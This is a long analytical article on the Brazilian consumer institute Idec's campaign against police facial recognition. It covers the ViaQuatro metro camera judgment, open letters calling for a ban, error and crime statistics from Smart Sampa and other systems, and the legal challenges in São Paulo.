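# Idec's campaigning against facial recognition in public security in Brazil

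## Why does a consumer institute want police facial recognition banned?

Idec, the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Protection, is a non-profit association that represents consumers in court, before regulators and in public debate. Since 2021 it has also called, mostly alongside others, for a ban on facial recognition in public security, the term in Brazilian law for police work to preserve public order and protect people and property. It helped draft a global open letter in 2021 and signed another in 2022, from the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"). It also belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Rights in Network Coalition), an alliance of more than 50 Brazilian digital rights organisations.

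Idec is maintained by its members and declares itself independent of governments, companies and parties. It says it was founded in July 1987, while *Biometria facial, acesso à saúde e direito fundamental à proteção de dados* (Navarrete, Contri and colleagues, 2023), a note by six Idec researchers, gives 1986. The note describes Idec's task broadly enough to include users of public services as well as shoppers. Those users include metro passengers, the group concerned in Idec's lawsuit over cameras that read faces.

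### From a camera to a police stop

A camera in a street or station captures an image. Software finds the faces in it, cuts them out of the background and standardises the lighting, colour and tilt of the head. It then measures features such as the shape and position of the mouth, nose and eyebrows and the distances between them, and stores the result as a set of numbers called a template. InternetLab (2020), a São Paulo research centre, described these steps in a guide written with Idec, along with three things the software can do next. It can sort the face by age, sex or mood. It can also compare the face with one stored face, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, or with many stored faces to identify the person.

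Police use one-to-many comparison, in which software checks the facial template of each passer-by against those of everyone on a list, such as wanted people, and gives each pair a similarity score. A score above a threshold chosen beforehand by the system's operator sets off an alert, and officers then decide whether to stop the person. *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Moreira, 2022), the campaign's handbook for lawyers, describes a 2019 case from Rio de Janeiro in which the system put a woman's match at more than 70%. Police mistook her for someone who was already in prison, took her to a station and let her go only when relatives arrived with her identity document.

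A higher threshold would have spared some people like her but also missed some of the people on the list. At any threshold, the software has to compare every face in view with the list, even though nearly all of them belong to people who aren't on it. The campaign's main argument starts from this fact.

### The metro cameras that read faces for advertisers

Idec came to facial recognition through a case about advertising. ViaQuatro, the private company that operates Line 4 (Yellow) of the São Paulo metro, had installed advertising screens with cameras beside them in seven stations, which it called Digital Interactive Doors. The software counted the people in front of a screen and estimated their sex, age group and emotional reaction to the advertisement. Nobody told the passengers. In 2018 Idec brought a public civil action, a lawsuit that public bodies or associations may bring for a whole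 group of people. Conceição (2021), the judge who decided the case, recorded that Idec demanded an end to the collection of face data without consent, compensation for passengers, and at least R$100 million in collective damages. Early in the case the court ordered ViaQuatro to switch the cameras off within 48 hours or be fined R$50,000 a day, and later to put stickers on them. The state's Public Defenders' Office joined Idec as co-plaintiff.

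ViaQuatro answered that its system detected faces but did not recognise them. The company said the system stored no images and produced only statistics that nobody could use to identify a passenger. As evidence, it offered an expert report from another lawsuit, which three individuals had brought over the same equipment and lost.

Conceição refused to admit the report because Idec had had no chance to question the expert, who had examined identical machines rather than the ones in the stations. ViaQuatro carried the burden of proving what its system did, and it had never asked for an inspection. Idec therefore won partly because ViaQuatro had failed to prove a point that other evidence might have shown to be true. Conceição also wrote that even detection alone seemed to involve biometric data, which the LGPD (Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018) treats as sensitive. Using such data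 for advertising therefore required the passengers' specific consent.

Her judgment of 7 May 2021 barred ViaQuatro from collecting passengers' images without prior consent and set collective damages at R$100,000, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. She found that sum excessive because nobody had shown that the company shared the images or kept them permanently, and she feared it would affect fares or service quality. Both sides appealed (Global Freedom of Expression, *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo*, 2022). On 10 May 2023 the state's Court of Justice (TJSP) raised the damages to R$500,000, payable to a public fund. Idec (2023) called the ruling "a real victory for consumers" and noted that ViaQuatro could still appeal.

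The first judgment only partly supports a campaign against police cameras. Conceição accepted that a momentary, anonymous reading of a face can already be an intrusion that the law restrains. But she contrasted ViaQuatro's cameras with security systems that collect images for passengers' safety or for law enforcement, which "would not only be acceptable, but necessary". She made this remark in passing, about image collection in general, and no party had asked her to rule on matching faces against a list of wanted persons. Still, anyone who uses the judgment to argue against police cameras has to address the remark.

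### From consent to a ban

During the lawsuit, Idec sent notices to other companies asking how they used facial recognition. These included the clothing chain Hering and the bank Itaú, which used it on customers, and the ride-hailing firm 99, which used it to confirm drivers' identities. In 2020 Senacon, the federal consumer secretariat, penalised Hering over cameras in a São Paulo shop, in a case it had opened after learning of Idec's notice. By then Idec had also begun to speak about public cameras. Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*, a September 2019 report on the technology's spread, cited the Idec lawyer Bárbara Simão, among others.

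In June 2021, a month after the ViaQuatro judgment, Amnesty International and more than 170 other organisations signed an open letter calling for a ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance. Idec drafted the letter with Amnesty, Access Now, European Digital Rights, Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation. They wanted governments to prohibit such surveillance in all publicly accessible spaces, whether the state or a private firm carried it out. They argued that anonymising the data or processing them only inside the camera makes no difference, because the tool still singles people out. Idec had just won a similar point against ViaQuatro.

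The Brazilian campaign followed nine months later with Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), dated 8 March. Idec was one of dozens of signatories. They object first that the cameras can follow people everywhere, which may deter them from meeting, speaking or protesting, and that scanning everyone treats everyone as a suspect. Other reasons are more particular to Brazil, which has the third-largest prison population in the world. The signatories expect the technology to aggravate the racism of the country's penal system. They also point to wrong matches in other countries, and to software that classifies people as male or female in a country where many trans people are killed.

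The signatories also distrust the contracts with private firms, which supply much of the equipment, some of it as donations, and may cite trade secrecy when citizens ask what happens to the data. They give the example of Axon, an American company that gave body cameras to police departments and then used the footage to develop its own artificial intelligence.

From this they derive five demands, all confined to public security:

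1. Every level of government should prohibit facial recognition, including under contracts with private suppliers.
2. Governments should halt existing projects and give people whose rights they violated a way to seek redress.
3. Governments should publish impact reports with spending, stops, arrests and rates of false positives (alerts that name the wrong person) and of missed matches. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, should insist on these where necessary.
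4. Companies should stop supplying the technology for policing, and banks and development agencies should stop paying for it.
5. Public defenders, prosecutors and the ANPD should work for the ban, in court if need be.

The 2021 letter grants that a moratorium, a milder request than a ban, could halt the technology while people gathered evidence and debated it, but holds that the outcome is already clear. The Brazilian signatories agree. They describe the problems as inseparable from the use of the technology, so a pause would not resolve them. Their third demand is a little at odds with this position, since it asks for the same figures that an undecided legislator would want, but they seem to want them as a record of harm done.

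The public record shows little about what Idec did in the campaign beyond signing. Moreira wrote the December 2022 handbook, and its credits name several other contributors and the coalition, but not Idec. On 22 May 2024 in Brussels, the US-based Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) gave its International Privacy Champion Award to the campaign as a whole. Idec can claim a share in that award as a signatory and a member of the coalition.

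Most of Idec's documented work is on related efforts. Pablo Nunes of CESeC, a Rio de Janeiro research centre on public security, told Brasil de Fato that Idec, CESeC and two other groups had written a model bill for a ban under the name #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get Out of My Face"). *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, an academic study based partly on interviews with members, describes #SaiDaMinhaCara and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira as separate coalitions in regular dialogue. In the month of the open letter, Idec was also among five plaintiffs suing the São Paulo Metro company over its facial recognition cameras, as Thomé (2022) recorded in an early decision.

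### Would a perfect system still do harm?

Supporters of police facial recognition often reply to the critics that the software will improve. The signatories' answer is the boldest part of their letter. Constant, indiscriminate surveillance is in their view a violation in itself, with or without mistakes. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. To find one wanted person in a crowd, the software must read the face of everyone in it.
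2. Almost all of those people are under no suspicion, and they have no practical way to refuse.
3. Reading people's faces on such terms violates their rights, whatever the software does with the result.
4. Therefore a system that never named the wrong person would violate their rights as well.

The first premise just describes one-to-many comparison. The second holds for streets and stations, where people have to go, so the argument depends on whether the third is true.

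The signatories also make an argument that does not depend on the software being less accurate for some groups. They write that making it work equally well on every group would make black people, trans people and other persecuted groups easier to map and follow. The 2021 letter had put this more sharply, saying that greater accuracy would only perfect the systems "as instruments of surveillance". Moreira recounts a 2021 incident in Salvador that gives an idea of what they fear. Military police stopped an administrative assistant named Davi at a bus stop and told him that the system had identified him in the metro and that they had followed him for 15 stations. He was the wrong man, but the tracking would have been just as complete if the match had been correct.

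The third premise, however, is open to question. An officer at a station gate with a sheet of photographs also looks at every face, and few would say that this violates anyone's rights. A law could confine the list to people with arrest warrants for serious crimes, limit the places and hours of use, make the software erase every template that matched nobody, and require an officer to check each alert before a stop. Most passers-by would then undergo a momentary comparison that left no trace, and the police might find some dangerous people. It is hard to see why that must be disproportionate. Civil liberties groups themselves have worked on conditions of this kind. *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025), from INCLO, an international network of such groups, sets minimum principles for any police use, including a legal duty to assess strict necessity, proportionality and the effect on fundamental rights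 before each new form of deployment. Even the United Nations resolution of October 2021 that the Brazilian signatories cite expresses concern about states using these technologies without due safeguards, which fits regulation at least as well as prohibition.

The signatories reject this route in advance. They write that no technical or legal protection could remove the threat entirely, and that proven benefits would not make the restriction of privacy proportionate. The second claim is premature, because a test of proportionality compares a particular intrusion with a particular gain, and they announce the result before either is known.

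Their warning that governments may turn the technology on chosen groups is a better reply. The officer with the photographs forgets most faces and stands at one gate, whereas Smart Sampa, the city of São Paulo's surveillance programme, was planned for 20,000 cameras. Once such a network exists, the authorities can extend the search from murderers to demonstrators by changing the list. People walking past cannot tell whether this has happened or whether their face templates have been erased. Because they cannot check that the police are following the rules, they have some reason to behave as if the police are not.

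This reply rests on a prediction that Brazilian authorities will not reliably keep to limits that outsiders can hardly check, which is a different argument from the claim that surveillance is a violation "in itself". If the prediction is right, better accuracy would not solve the problem, and safeguards on paper would not help much. If an independent body could verify the list and the erasures, a narrow search for wanted people would be much harder to condemn. The letter therefore supports the more modest view that a flat prohibition is easier to enforce than a set of conditions, without establishing that every possible use is a violation. The modest view is respectable, but it depends on how the police have behaved.

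### Why a shop may do what the police may not

Idec does not ask for a ban on all private uses. InternetLab and Idec's *Facial Recognition and the Private Sector*, the English summary of the 2020 guide, advises companies to consider first whether a less invasive method would do. A company that goes ahead should get consent before the camera starts, serve customers who refuse, use the data only for the agreed purpose, and delete the images once it has extracted what it needs. Cameras should be placed where customers can avoid them without losing access to goods or freedom of movement.

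Idec tolerates private uses of facial recognition more than it approves of them. In its later opinion on blocks of flats and shops, it recommends avoiding facial recognition for entry and considers making it compulsory an abusive practice under the Consumer Defence Code. Navarrete and colleagues, writing about health insurers in 2023, state in Idec's name that it favours a ban in public security and public places. They would also prefer that insurers not use facial biometrics, but because some already do, they propose conditions, including that patients must always be able to show a card instead.

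Idec judges private uses of facial recognition by whether people can refuse and still get the service. A camera over a public street fails that test because passers-by can't opt out, which explains most of the difference between Idec's positions on private and police use. Idec and InternetLab also warned in 2020 that face data collected by companies could become a basis for surveillance if the companies shared it with the police.

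Idec cannot base its whole case on consent, however. Police do not ask a fugitive's permission to look for him, and the LGPD largely exempts public security from its rules. Consumer-law reasoning gives Idec grounds to distrust police cameras, but to justify a ban, Idec also needs the argument about reuse and unverifiable limits.

The texts that Idec has put its name to also differ on which uses of facial recognition should be allowed. For example, a shop might compare every customer's face with a list of suspected thieves that it shares with other shops. The 2021 letter singles out such shared lists as a danger and calls for a ban on private systems that enable mass surveillance. The 2022 demands cover only public security, so they would not apply to the shop unless it was working for the police. Under the 2020 guide, whether the shop could do this would depend on whether the customers had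 agreed.

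## Do the figures on errors and crime support the case for a ban?

In November 2022 Idec and Lapin, a Brazilian research group on internet policy, asked prosecutors to act against Smart Sampa. Their complaint, which the news site Tudo em Dia quoted, cited figures from two earlier systems. In Feira de Santana, in the state of Bahia, only 3.6% of the 903 alerts during the 2019 carnival led to arrest warrants. At Rio de Janeiro's Maracanã stadium, police detained eleven people after alerts, and seven of them were the wrong people. The campaign's open letter adds a figure of 98% for British police.

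These numbers describe alerts or detentions, not all the faces scanned. A reader who hears that a system is wrong 96% of the time may well think it misidentifies 96% of the faces it scans.

### Where the numbers come from

The Feira de Santana event was the Micareta, an out-of-season carnival. The AI Incident Database, an online archive of AI failures, traces the 3.6% figure to an April 2019 press release from Bahia's public security secretariat. According to Brasil de Fato, the cameras captured the faces of more than 1.3 million people and the software raised 903 alerts, after which police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. Someone seems to have added the warrants and arrests, since the total of 33 is about 3.6% of 903. If police arrested the 15 people under some of the 18 warrants, that total counts them twice and the correct share is 2%, which would slightly strengthen Idec's point.

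The remaining alerts were not necessarily false positives. Officers may have failed to find the person in the crowd, or several cameras may have raised alerts for the same face. Even if all of them were false, that would be roughly one mistake for every 1,500 faces.

Figures from Salvador's main carnival that year come closer to measuring harm, because they include people police took in. The secretariat, SSP-BA (2019), listed 152 positive alerts, 32 people stopped and taken in, and one arrest, on a homicide warrant. If that list is complete, police took in 31 people they had no reason to arrest.

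The Maracanã figure also counts people rather than alerts, which makes it more serious than the Feira de Santana figure. Idec and Lapin attribute it to an admission by Rio's military police secretariat. They write that the system erred in 63% of cases, but there were only eleven cases. Treating the eleven as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 89%, and even an error rate at the low end of that range would be bad.

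The British figure of 98% is of little use for judging a Brazilian system, because the share of false alerts depends on the software, the match threshold, the watchlist and the crowd, which all differ between deployments.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Wanted people are very rare in a crowd. At Salvador's 2024 carnival, the checkpoints counted about 11 million entries, and facial recognition led to 34 arrests, as reported in Jornal da Chapada's *Bahia carnaval termina sem morte violenta com 36 presos pelo reconhecimento facial* (2024). That is about one arrest for every 320,000 entries.

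Suppose that a system scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are wanted, and finds 90 of those 100. Suppose also that its false match rate, the share of scanned people not on the list whom it wrongly matches to someone on it, is 1 in 1,000. Then:

- correct alerts = 90
- false positives = 999,900 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are wrong = 1,000 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 92%

The same software correctly classifies 99.9% of the people it scans. Both percentages are true, so a supplier could advertise this one while a campaigner quoted the first.

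A stricter threshold could lower the 92%, however. If it cut the false match rate to 1 in 100,000 and the system still found 80 of the wanted people, there would be only 10 false positives, or 11% of alerts. A high share of wrong alerts is therefore an argument against a particular system at a particular setting. Extending that argument to all such systems would require showing that police can't or won't use better settings.

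An overall rate can also hide a difference between groups. Divide the same crowd into two equal groups, with equal numbers of wanted people, and let the software make more mistakes with one of them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| False match rate | 3 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| False positives | 750 | 250 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 45 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 94% | 85% |

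The overall figures do not change, because the total is still 1,000 false positives, but an innocent person in group A is three times as likely to set off an alert. This gap looks small when we compare the shares of alerts that are wrong, 94% and 85%. Its full size appears only in each group's false match rate, which can't be calculated without knowing how many people in each group were scanned.

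### From an alert to a stop in São Paulo

Idec and Lapin's figures date from early trials. São Paulo has since published results from a much larger system, Smart Sampa. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, the city government's first report on the system, describes how it handles alerts. The software raised an alert at 90% similarity until February 2025, when the city raised the threshold to 92%. An operator from the municipal guard checks each alert before sending a patrol, confirming that the warrant is active, comparing the two faces and watching the video. The table combines that report with Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, which covers the following six months.

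| Outcome | Nov 2024 to May 2025 | May to Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a station, then released: warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 |
| Taken to a station, then released: faulty records | 6 | 5 |
| Taken to a station, then released: face-match error | 23 | 36 |

Over the year, police took 59 people to a station because of a face-match error, 2.3% of the 2,580 they stopped. This is the authorities' best evidence. It suggests that trained operators can filter out most false positives before an officer approaches anyone, and it makes the Maracanã figure a poor guide to how a system with checks will perform.

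The city publishes neither the number of faces scanned nor the number of alerts, so outsiders cannot calculate the false match rate or tell how many alerts the operators dismissed. The city also states that face-match errors led to no arrests, which is true only in the sense that the police released all 59 people after taking them to a station.

Outdated warrants caused 141 of these trips, and misidentifications caused 59. In the warrant cases, the software had found the right person, but nobody had updated the national warrant database after, for example, a court released, acquitted or pardoned them. Better facial recognition would not have prevented those trips.

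Errors also increased as the system grew. Of the first 23 face-match errors, 17 came before the city raised the threshold and six afterwards, but there were 36 in the next six months. The Prefeitura de São Paulo attributes the increase partly to the list, which grew from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, and partly to the additional cameras. This explanation is plausible, because comparing a passer-by with twice as many faces creates about twice as many chances of a false match. It also means that a low error rate today does not guarantee a low rate with a larger network or a longer list.

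### People whom the police stopped by mistake

CESeC collected 24 cases of error across Brazil between 2019 and April 2025, as Rodrigues (2025) reported for the public news agency Agência Brasil. São Paulo alone recorded almost as many in the first six months covered by its figures, so CESeC's list must miss most errors.

The best-known case involves João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer. In April 2024 military police removed him from the stands during a football final in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, and searched him roughly in a separate room. They did not tell him that the system had confused him with a fugitive until they had checked all his documents. Bastos, who is black, described the episode on social media, and the state government suspended the police's use of the technology.

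INCLO's Brazilian partners describe other cases. At a street festival in Aracaju in 2024, police stopped an innocent black woman three times after the system matched her face. She wet herself from nerves during one of the stops, and police took her away. That year a system also wrongly identified a Brazilian army soldier as a fugitive, apparently because officers had not followed the protocols. In 2025 a camera at a São Paulo health clinic matched an 80-year-old black man to a white man accused of rape, and police released him after ten hours. *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*, Fernández Barrio's 2026 report for the news agency AFP, also found that mistaken arrests had marred Smart Sampa's successes.

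These cases show that human checks can fail even when the difference between two men ought to be obvious. They don't show how often this happens, because the press hears of only some mistakes. Rodrigues quotes CESeC and the federal public defenders as finding that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil rested on a mistaken identification. This broader claim is harder to accept, because Rodrigues gives no number of stops and the claim can't be true of São Paulo if the city's published figures are right. In those figures, nine in ten stops ended in an arrest on a valid warrant.

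The opportunities for error are increasing in any case. CESeC's O Panóptico counted at least 195 facial recognition projects in 2023, according to Rápido no Ar. By September 2025 there were 442, with 87 million people potentially under surveillance, according to Nunes in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*. The 87 million figure is an estimate of the population exposed to the cameras, and nobody has counted how many people the software has scanned.

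### Error and discrimination

The complaint to prosecutors also alleged that Smart Sampa would harm black people most. Campaigners often support this with CESeC's finding that more than 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were black. Rápido no Ar reports that CESeC had identified 184 arrests that year, but not in how many of them it knew the person's race or which states they took place in. If CESeC could establish race only where police had released a photograph, the 90% covers only those cases. The figure would also be less surprising in Salvador, where most residents are black, than in the largely white south.

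Even with those details, the figure could not measure errors in the software. When police arrest someone on a valid warrant, the match was correct. A system that never made a mistake could produce the same 90% if judges issued most warrants against black people or if the police put most cameras where black people live. To separate these causes, one would have to compare the racial make-up of three groups:

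1. the people whom the cameras scan,
2. the people on the list,
3. the people whom the system wrongly matches.

A difference between the first two would point to the courts and the police. Only a difference between the first and third would show that the software makes more mistakes with one group.

Pablo Nunes of CESeC told Rápido no Ar that facial recognition had intensified an existing pattern, in which the police arrest young black men for non-violent offences, mostly under the drug law. This is a serious objection, but it applies as much to the way Brazil issues and enforces warrants, which would continue after a ban on the cameras.

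The evidence on software errors comes from laboratory tests. Rodrigues cites international research in which some error rates were 10 to 100 times higher for black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a national survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders (DPU), lists the US standards institute NIST, which tests commercial algorithms, among the bodies that warn of discriminatory risks. Nunes adds that studies from 2025 still find such biases despite technical progress. In a much-quoted 2018 test, software guessed the sex of darker-skinned women wrongly 34.7% of the time, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a list.

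Results like these give good reason to suspect a gap in Brazil, but they don't show how large it is. Products differ widely, and the gap in each depends on the threshold and image quality. A Brazilian legislator needs a test of the software the police use, on Brazilian faces, with separate error rates by race and sex. No Brazilian police force seems to publish one. CESeC/DPU found a lack of public reports and independent audits across the country.

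São Paulo comes closest to settling the question because it breaks down outcomes by race, but its tables are not enough. Race is missing for 36 of the 59 people whom police took in because of face-match errors. Of the other 23, 15 are listed as black or brown, a share close to the six in ten among arrested people whose race the city recorded. Worse, the city takes race from the warrant, so when a match is wrong, the table apparently gives the race of the fugitive instead of the person taken in. By that method, the 80-year-old man at the clinic would be listed as white.

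The figures by sex are slightly more suggestive. Women were 7 of the 59 people taken in by mistake, or 12%, but 6% of those arrested. With only seven cases, the difference may be due to chance.

### Arrests, crime and the missing comparison

The authorities defend the technology mainly by citing the number of fugitives they catch. Bahia found 1,131 wanted people with it in 2024 and had made 2,397 arrests since 2019, according to Jornal do Sudoeste's *Reconhecimento Facial alcança 12 foragidos nas primeiras 48h de 2025* (2025). In October 2026 the city of São Paulo announced that its Smart Sampa system, which by then had 50,000 cameras, had sent 3,629 fugitives back to prison and helped police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act (Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*). The system also located 102 missing people in the year to November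 2025.

Many of the 6,850 arrests could still happen under a ban on facial recognition, because an operator who sees a robbery on an ordinary camera can send a patrol without knowing the robber's name. Arrests of fugitives are a better measure of what facial recognition adds, but the offences involved vary widely. Of the 1,198 people arrested in the second reporting period, the city lists 38 for homicide, 113 for robbery and 98 for drug trafficking. About half, 595, fall under "other", a category that includes traffic offences and unpaid child support.

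Arrests also don't show that crime has fallen. Police might have caught some of these people anyway, and answering alerts takes officers away from other work. Measuring the effect on crime requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system. CESeC used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places with the cameras to the change in places without them. If robberies fell by 12% where there were cameras and by 10% where there were none, for example, researchers would attribute about two percentage points of the fall to the cameras, then test whether chance could explain that difference. Nunes reports that the study found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators from a programme that costs R$10 million a month.

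The result depends on the assumption that crime would otherwise have moved in parallel in the two sets of places. Cameras are often installed where crime is already high or rising, which can bias the comparison. "No significant change" could also mean either that the effect is close to zero or that the data are too noisy to detect a useful effect. Nunes's presentation gives no margin of error, so it is impossible to tell which.

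Monteiro's *Public Security, Algorithmic Surveillance and Constitucional Safeguards* applied the same method to Smart Sampa and reached a similar conclusion, finding no significant effect on crime or police productivity. The productivity finding is more striking because the city presents arrests as the programme's great success. It would make sense if police would have made most of the camera-assisted arrests by other means. Monteiro's analysis may not be independent of CESeC's, so the two should not count as separate confirmations. Idec and Lapin's own evidence on crime is weaker. They noted that the main crime indicators did not fall during four months of Rio's pilot, but they had no comparison area to show whether crime would otherwise have risen.

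In August 2026 the consultancy LCA compared the monitoring systems of São Paulo, Paraná and Goiás and found marked differences in efficiency (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Na segurança, inteligência pode valer mais que quantidade de câmeras*). This suggests that a system's design may matter more than its number of cameras, which is a problem for a city that advertises having 50,000. But the comparison covered only systems in operation, so it cannot show whether any of them makes a place safer than it would be without one.

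Idec and its allies can fairly say that nobody has shown a reduction in crime, which counts heavily against the city in a dispute about proportionality. But this lack of evidence supports a suspension as much as a ban, because better evidence could still show a reduction. São Paulo could supply much of that evidence by publishing when each camera began matching faces, how many faces were scanned and how many alerts were raised. In October 2026, the Prefeitura de São Paulo's website for the programme still listed only the two transparency reports, the later of which ends in November 2025.

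## Is police facial recognition lawful, and what did the challenges in São Paulo achieve?

Police may run a programme of unproven benefit if the law allows it. The campaign's main legal argument is that Brazilian law does not, because Congress has never passed the statute that police facial recognition would need. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Software that identifies people by their faces uses biometric data, which article 5 of the LGPD classes as sensitive. Since a constitutional amendment in 2022, the protection of personal data has also been a fundamental right.
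2. Article 4 exempts the use of data solely for public security from most of the LGPD's rules. It also calls for a specific law to govern such use, with measures that are proportionate and strictly necessary.
3. Congress has not passed the specific law.
4. The state may restrict a fundamental right only where a law authorises it to.
5. Therefore police facial recognition has no legal basis.

### The missing law

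The third step still appears to hold in December 2026. Pires (2023), a judge ruling on Smart Sampa, could cite only pending bills. In October 2026 the National Human Rights Council (CNDH), a federal body, accused Smart Sampa of breaking rules on facial recognition. According to *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* (Crobelatti, 2026), the council relied on its own Resolution 17/2025. Article 4 calls for an act of Congress, and a council resolution does not meet that requirement.

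The campaign also has a practical reason for wanting Congress to set limits. In a booklet published by Fundação Heinrich Böll (2023), the campaigners ask who decides who counts as a suspect, and by what criteria, when there is no specific law. They cite the "anti-fascist dossier", which the federal Justice Ministry compiled on public servants it identified as anti-fascists.

The authorities dispute the fourth step and can reply that existing police powers suffice. The São Paulo Metro argued a version of this in court, citing a 1974 law on security in its stations. A police force could add that judges have already issued the warrants and that officers have a duty to carry them out. Nobody expects Congress to pass a separate statute for each tool officers use, such as a radio, a photograph or an ordinary camera.

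This point has some merit, because Article 4 covers much more than faces. Crime records and lists of wanted people are also personal data that the police use for public security, and if the missing law made all such use unlawful, the police could hardly work. The campaign therefore needs a narrower claim, that existing powers let officers look for a named fugitive but do not let them measure the face of everyone who passes. This is plausible, because a warrant authorises the arrest of one person and gives the police no authority over the rest of the crowd. But a judge could reasonably see the software as a faster way to do what an officer does with a sheet of photographs.

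The ANPD took a position between the two in its Technical Note 175/2023. It argued that data protection principles, including necessity, security and non-discrimination, still apply to public security despite the exemption. On this view, a programme that collects too much data or protects it badly can be unlawful even if Congress never passes the specific law. This gives campaigners a stronger case against a badly run system than against a careful one.

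Even if the campaign is right that police facial recognition lacks a legal basis, that only supports halting its use until Congress passes a law permitting it, which Congress could do at any time. The campaign has to rely on its other reasons to justify a longer ban.

### The suit against the São Paulo Metro

In March 2022 Idec took part of this argument to court in a public civil action against the state-owned São Paulo Metro company. It filed the suit with the state and federal public defenders' offices, the media-rights group Intervozes and the free-expression group Artigo 19. The plaintiffs had already used a separate court procedure to obtain information about the company's new surveillance system.

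In their petition, Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo (2022) and the other plaintiffs accused the Metro of processing passengers' biometric data without getting consent, explaining the purpose or assessing the risks. They argued that children's data needed stricter protection and that wrong matches would harm black and LGBT people most. They asked the court to ban mass, indiscriminate facial recognition in the Metro's stations and to award R$42.3 million in collective damages.

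Much of this depended on the LGPD's ordinary rules, including those on consent, and article 4 exempts public security from them. Presenting passengers as consumers of an essential service and the Metro as their supplier helped the plaintiffs, because the Consumer Defence Code and the law on users of public services contain no such exemption for the police. As a consumer institute, Idec could contribute particularly to this argument.

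The Metro replied that it was modernising its cameras, not building a system to recognise passengers. According to the summary of its defence by Tavares (2022), the TJSP's reporting judge, the software would mostly detect behaviour and objects, such as a person on the tracks or an abandoned bag, and would help staff decide when to add trains or slow the escalators. Staff would identify faces only in specific cases, for example to find a missing person, trace someone who had committed a crime on the premises or obey a court order. The company would store images on an internal network for 30 days before overwriting them, and would keep no database of particular people. It said it had an internal impact report, that consent was not the only lawful ground for using sensitive data, and that in any case article 4 applied.

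Two parts of this defence are hard to reconcile. Article 4 covers data used *solely* for public security, and a system that also manages crowds and escalators has other purposes. The article also bars private-law entities from such processing unless a public-law body supervises it. The Metro is a private-law company, though the state owns it. It answered that the 1974 law made it the competent authority for security on its premises. That may be right, but a law that old can hardly have set limits on facial recognition.

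On 22 March the first-instance judge, Thomé, granted a partial injunction that allowed the Metro to install the equipment but not to use it to capture or process passengers' biometric data for facial recognition. The technical requirements provided for storing images of all passengers, loading data from outside and connecting to other facial recognition systems, but neither the tender documents nor the contract set out the purposes and conditions of use. The Metro claimed it would be serving public security, but Thomé wrote that "nothing is formalised". She let the installation continue because the company had invested heavily and stopping the contract might cause irreversible losses.

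She also found that the system was not yet running. This made the injunction easy to grant, but it was a problem for the plaintiffs' claim for damages over illegal processing that they said had already happened.

The Metro appealed. On 12 April Tavares refused to suspend the injunction for the time being, reasoning that it did the company no harm because the system wasn't operating. About six months later the TJSP revoked the injunction. *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) explains that the court found neither the urgency nor the risk of serious harm that an injunction requires. The court described the petition's account of the risks as premature and inconclusive. The Metro had similarly argued that the plaintiffs could not plead urgency after waiting almost two years between requesting evidence and suing.

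The TJSP decided only that the plaintiffs had not shown enough danger to stop the system while the case went on, not that the system was lawful. The distinction made little practical difference, because the Metro had deployed facial recognition by the end of the year, according to Security Magazine's *São Paulo metro system deploys facial recognition in transit stations* (2022). The reversal seems to be the latest public ruling in the case.

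If someone challenges such a system before its cameras operate, a court can call the harm speculative, and once they are running, the operator can argue that switching them off would lose it money. Idec had an easier case against ViaQuatro, which had to prove what its cameras did.

### Smart Sampa's first tender

The city of São Paulo was meanwhile preparing a much larger system. Tudo em Dia dates the Smart Sampa tender to 17 November 2022, while Palhares and Villela date it to August, perhaps because they counted an earlier draft. The city wanted more than 20,000 cameras by 2024, at an estimated R$70 million a year. The cameras were to recognise wanted people, number plates, lost objects and "suspicious attitudes", a term the city did not define in the passage that drew most criticism.

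Two requirements in the tender supported the campaigners' case. Operators had to be able to search for people by characteristics such as "colour, face, clothes" and body shape. Colour is listed first and separately from clothes, which suggests it means skin colour. The cameras also had to detect *vadiagem*, which means loitering or vagrancy and is the name of an old petty offence in Brazilian law.

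On 22 November the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira published a protest note, *Nota de repúdio à Plataforma de Videomonitoramento Smart Sampa* (2022). The signatories asked the city to suspend the tender and hold public hearings, to give people more time to understand the plan and respond. At a city council hearing, the chair also spoke of receiving the news "with much concern" (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2022).

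Idec and Lapin filed their complaint with state prosecutors on 30 November. They cited the error figures from Feira de Santana and Rio, and also objected to a plan to monitor Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. The software would sort posts into positive, neutral and negative, and they warned that the city could use people's posts against them. This objection was separate from facial recognition, but it was a good one, because the city does not need to know whether residents' posts are favourable in order to find fugitives.

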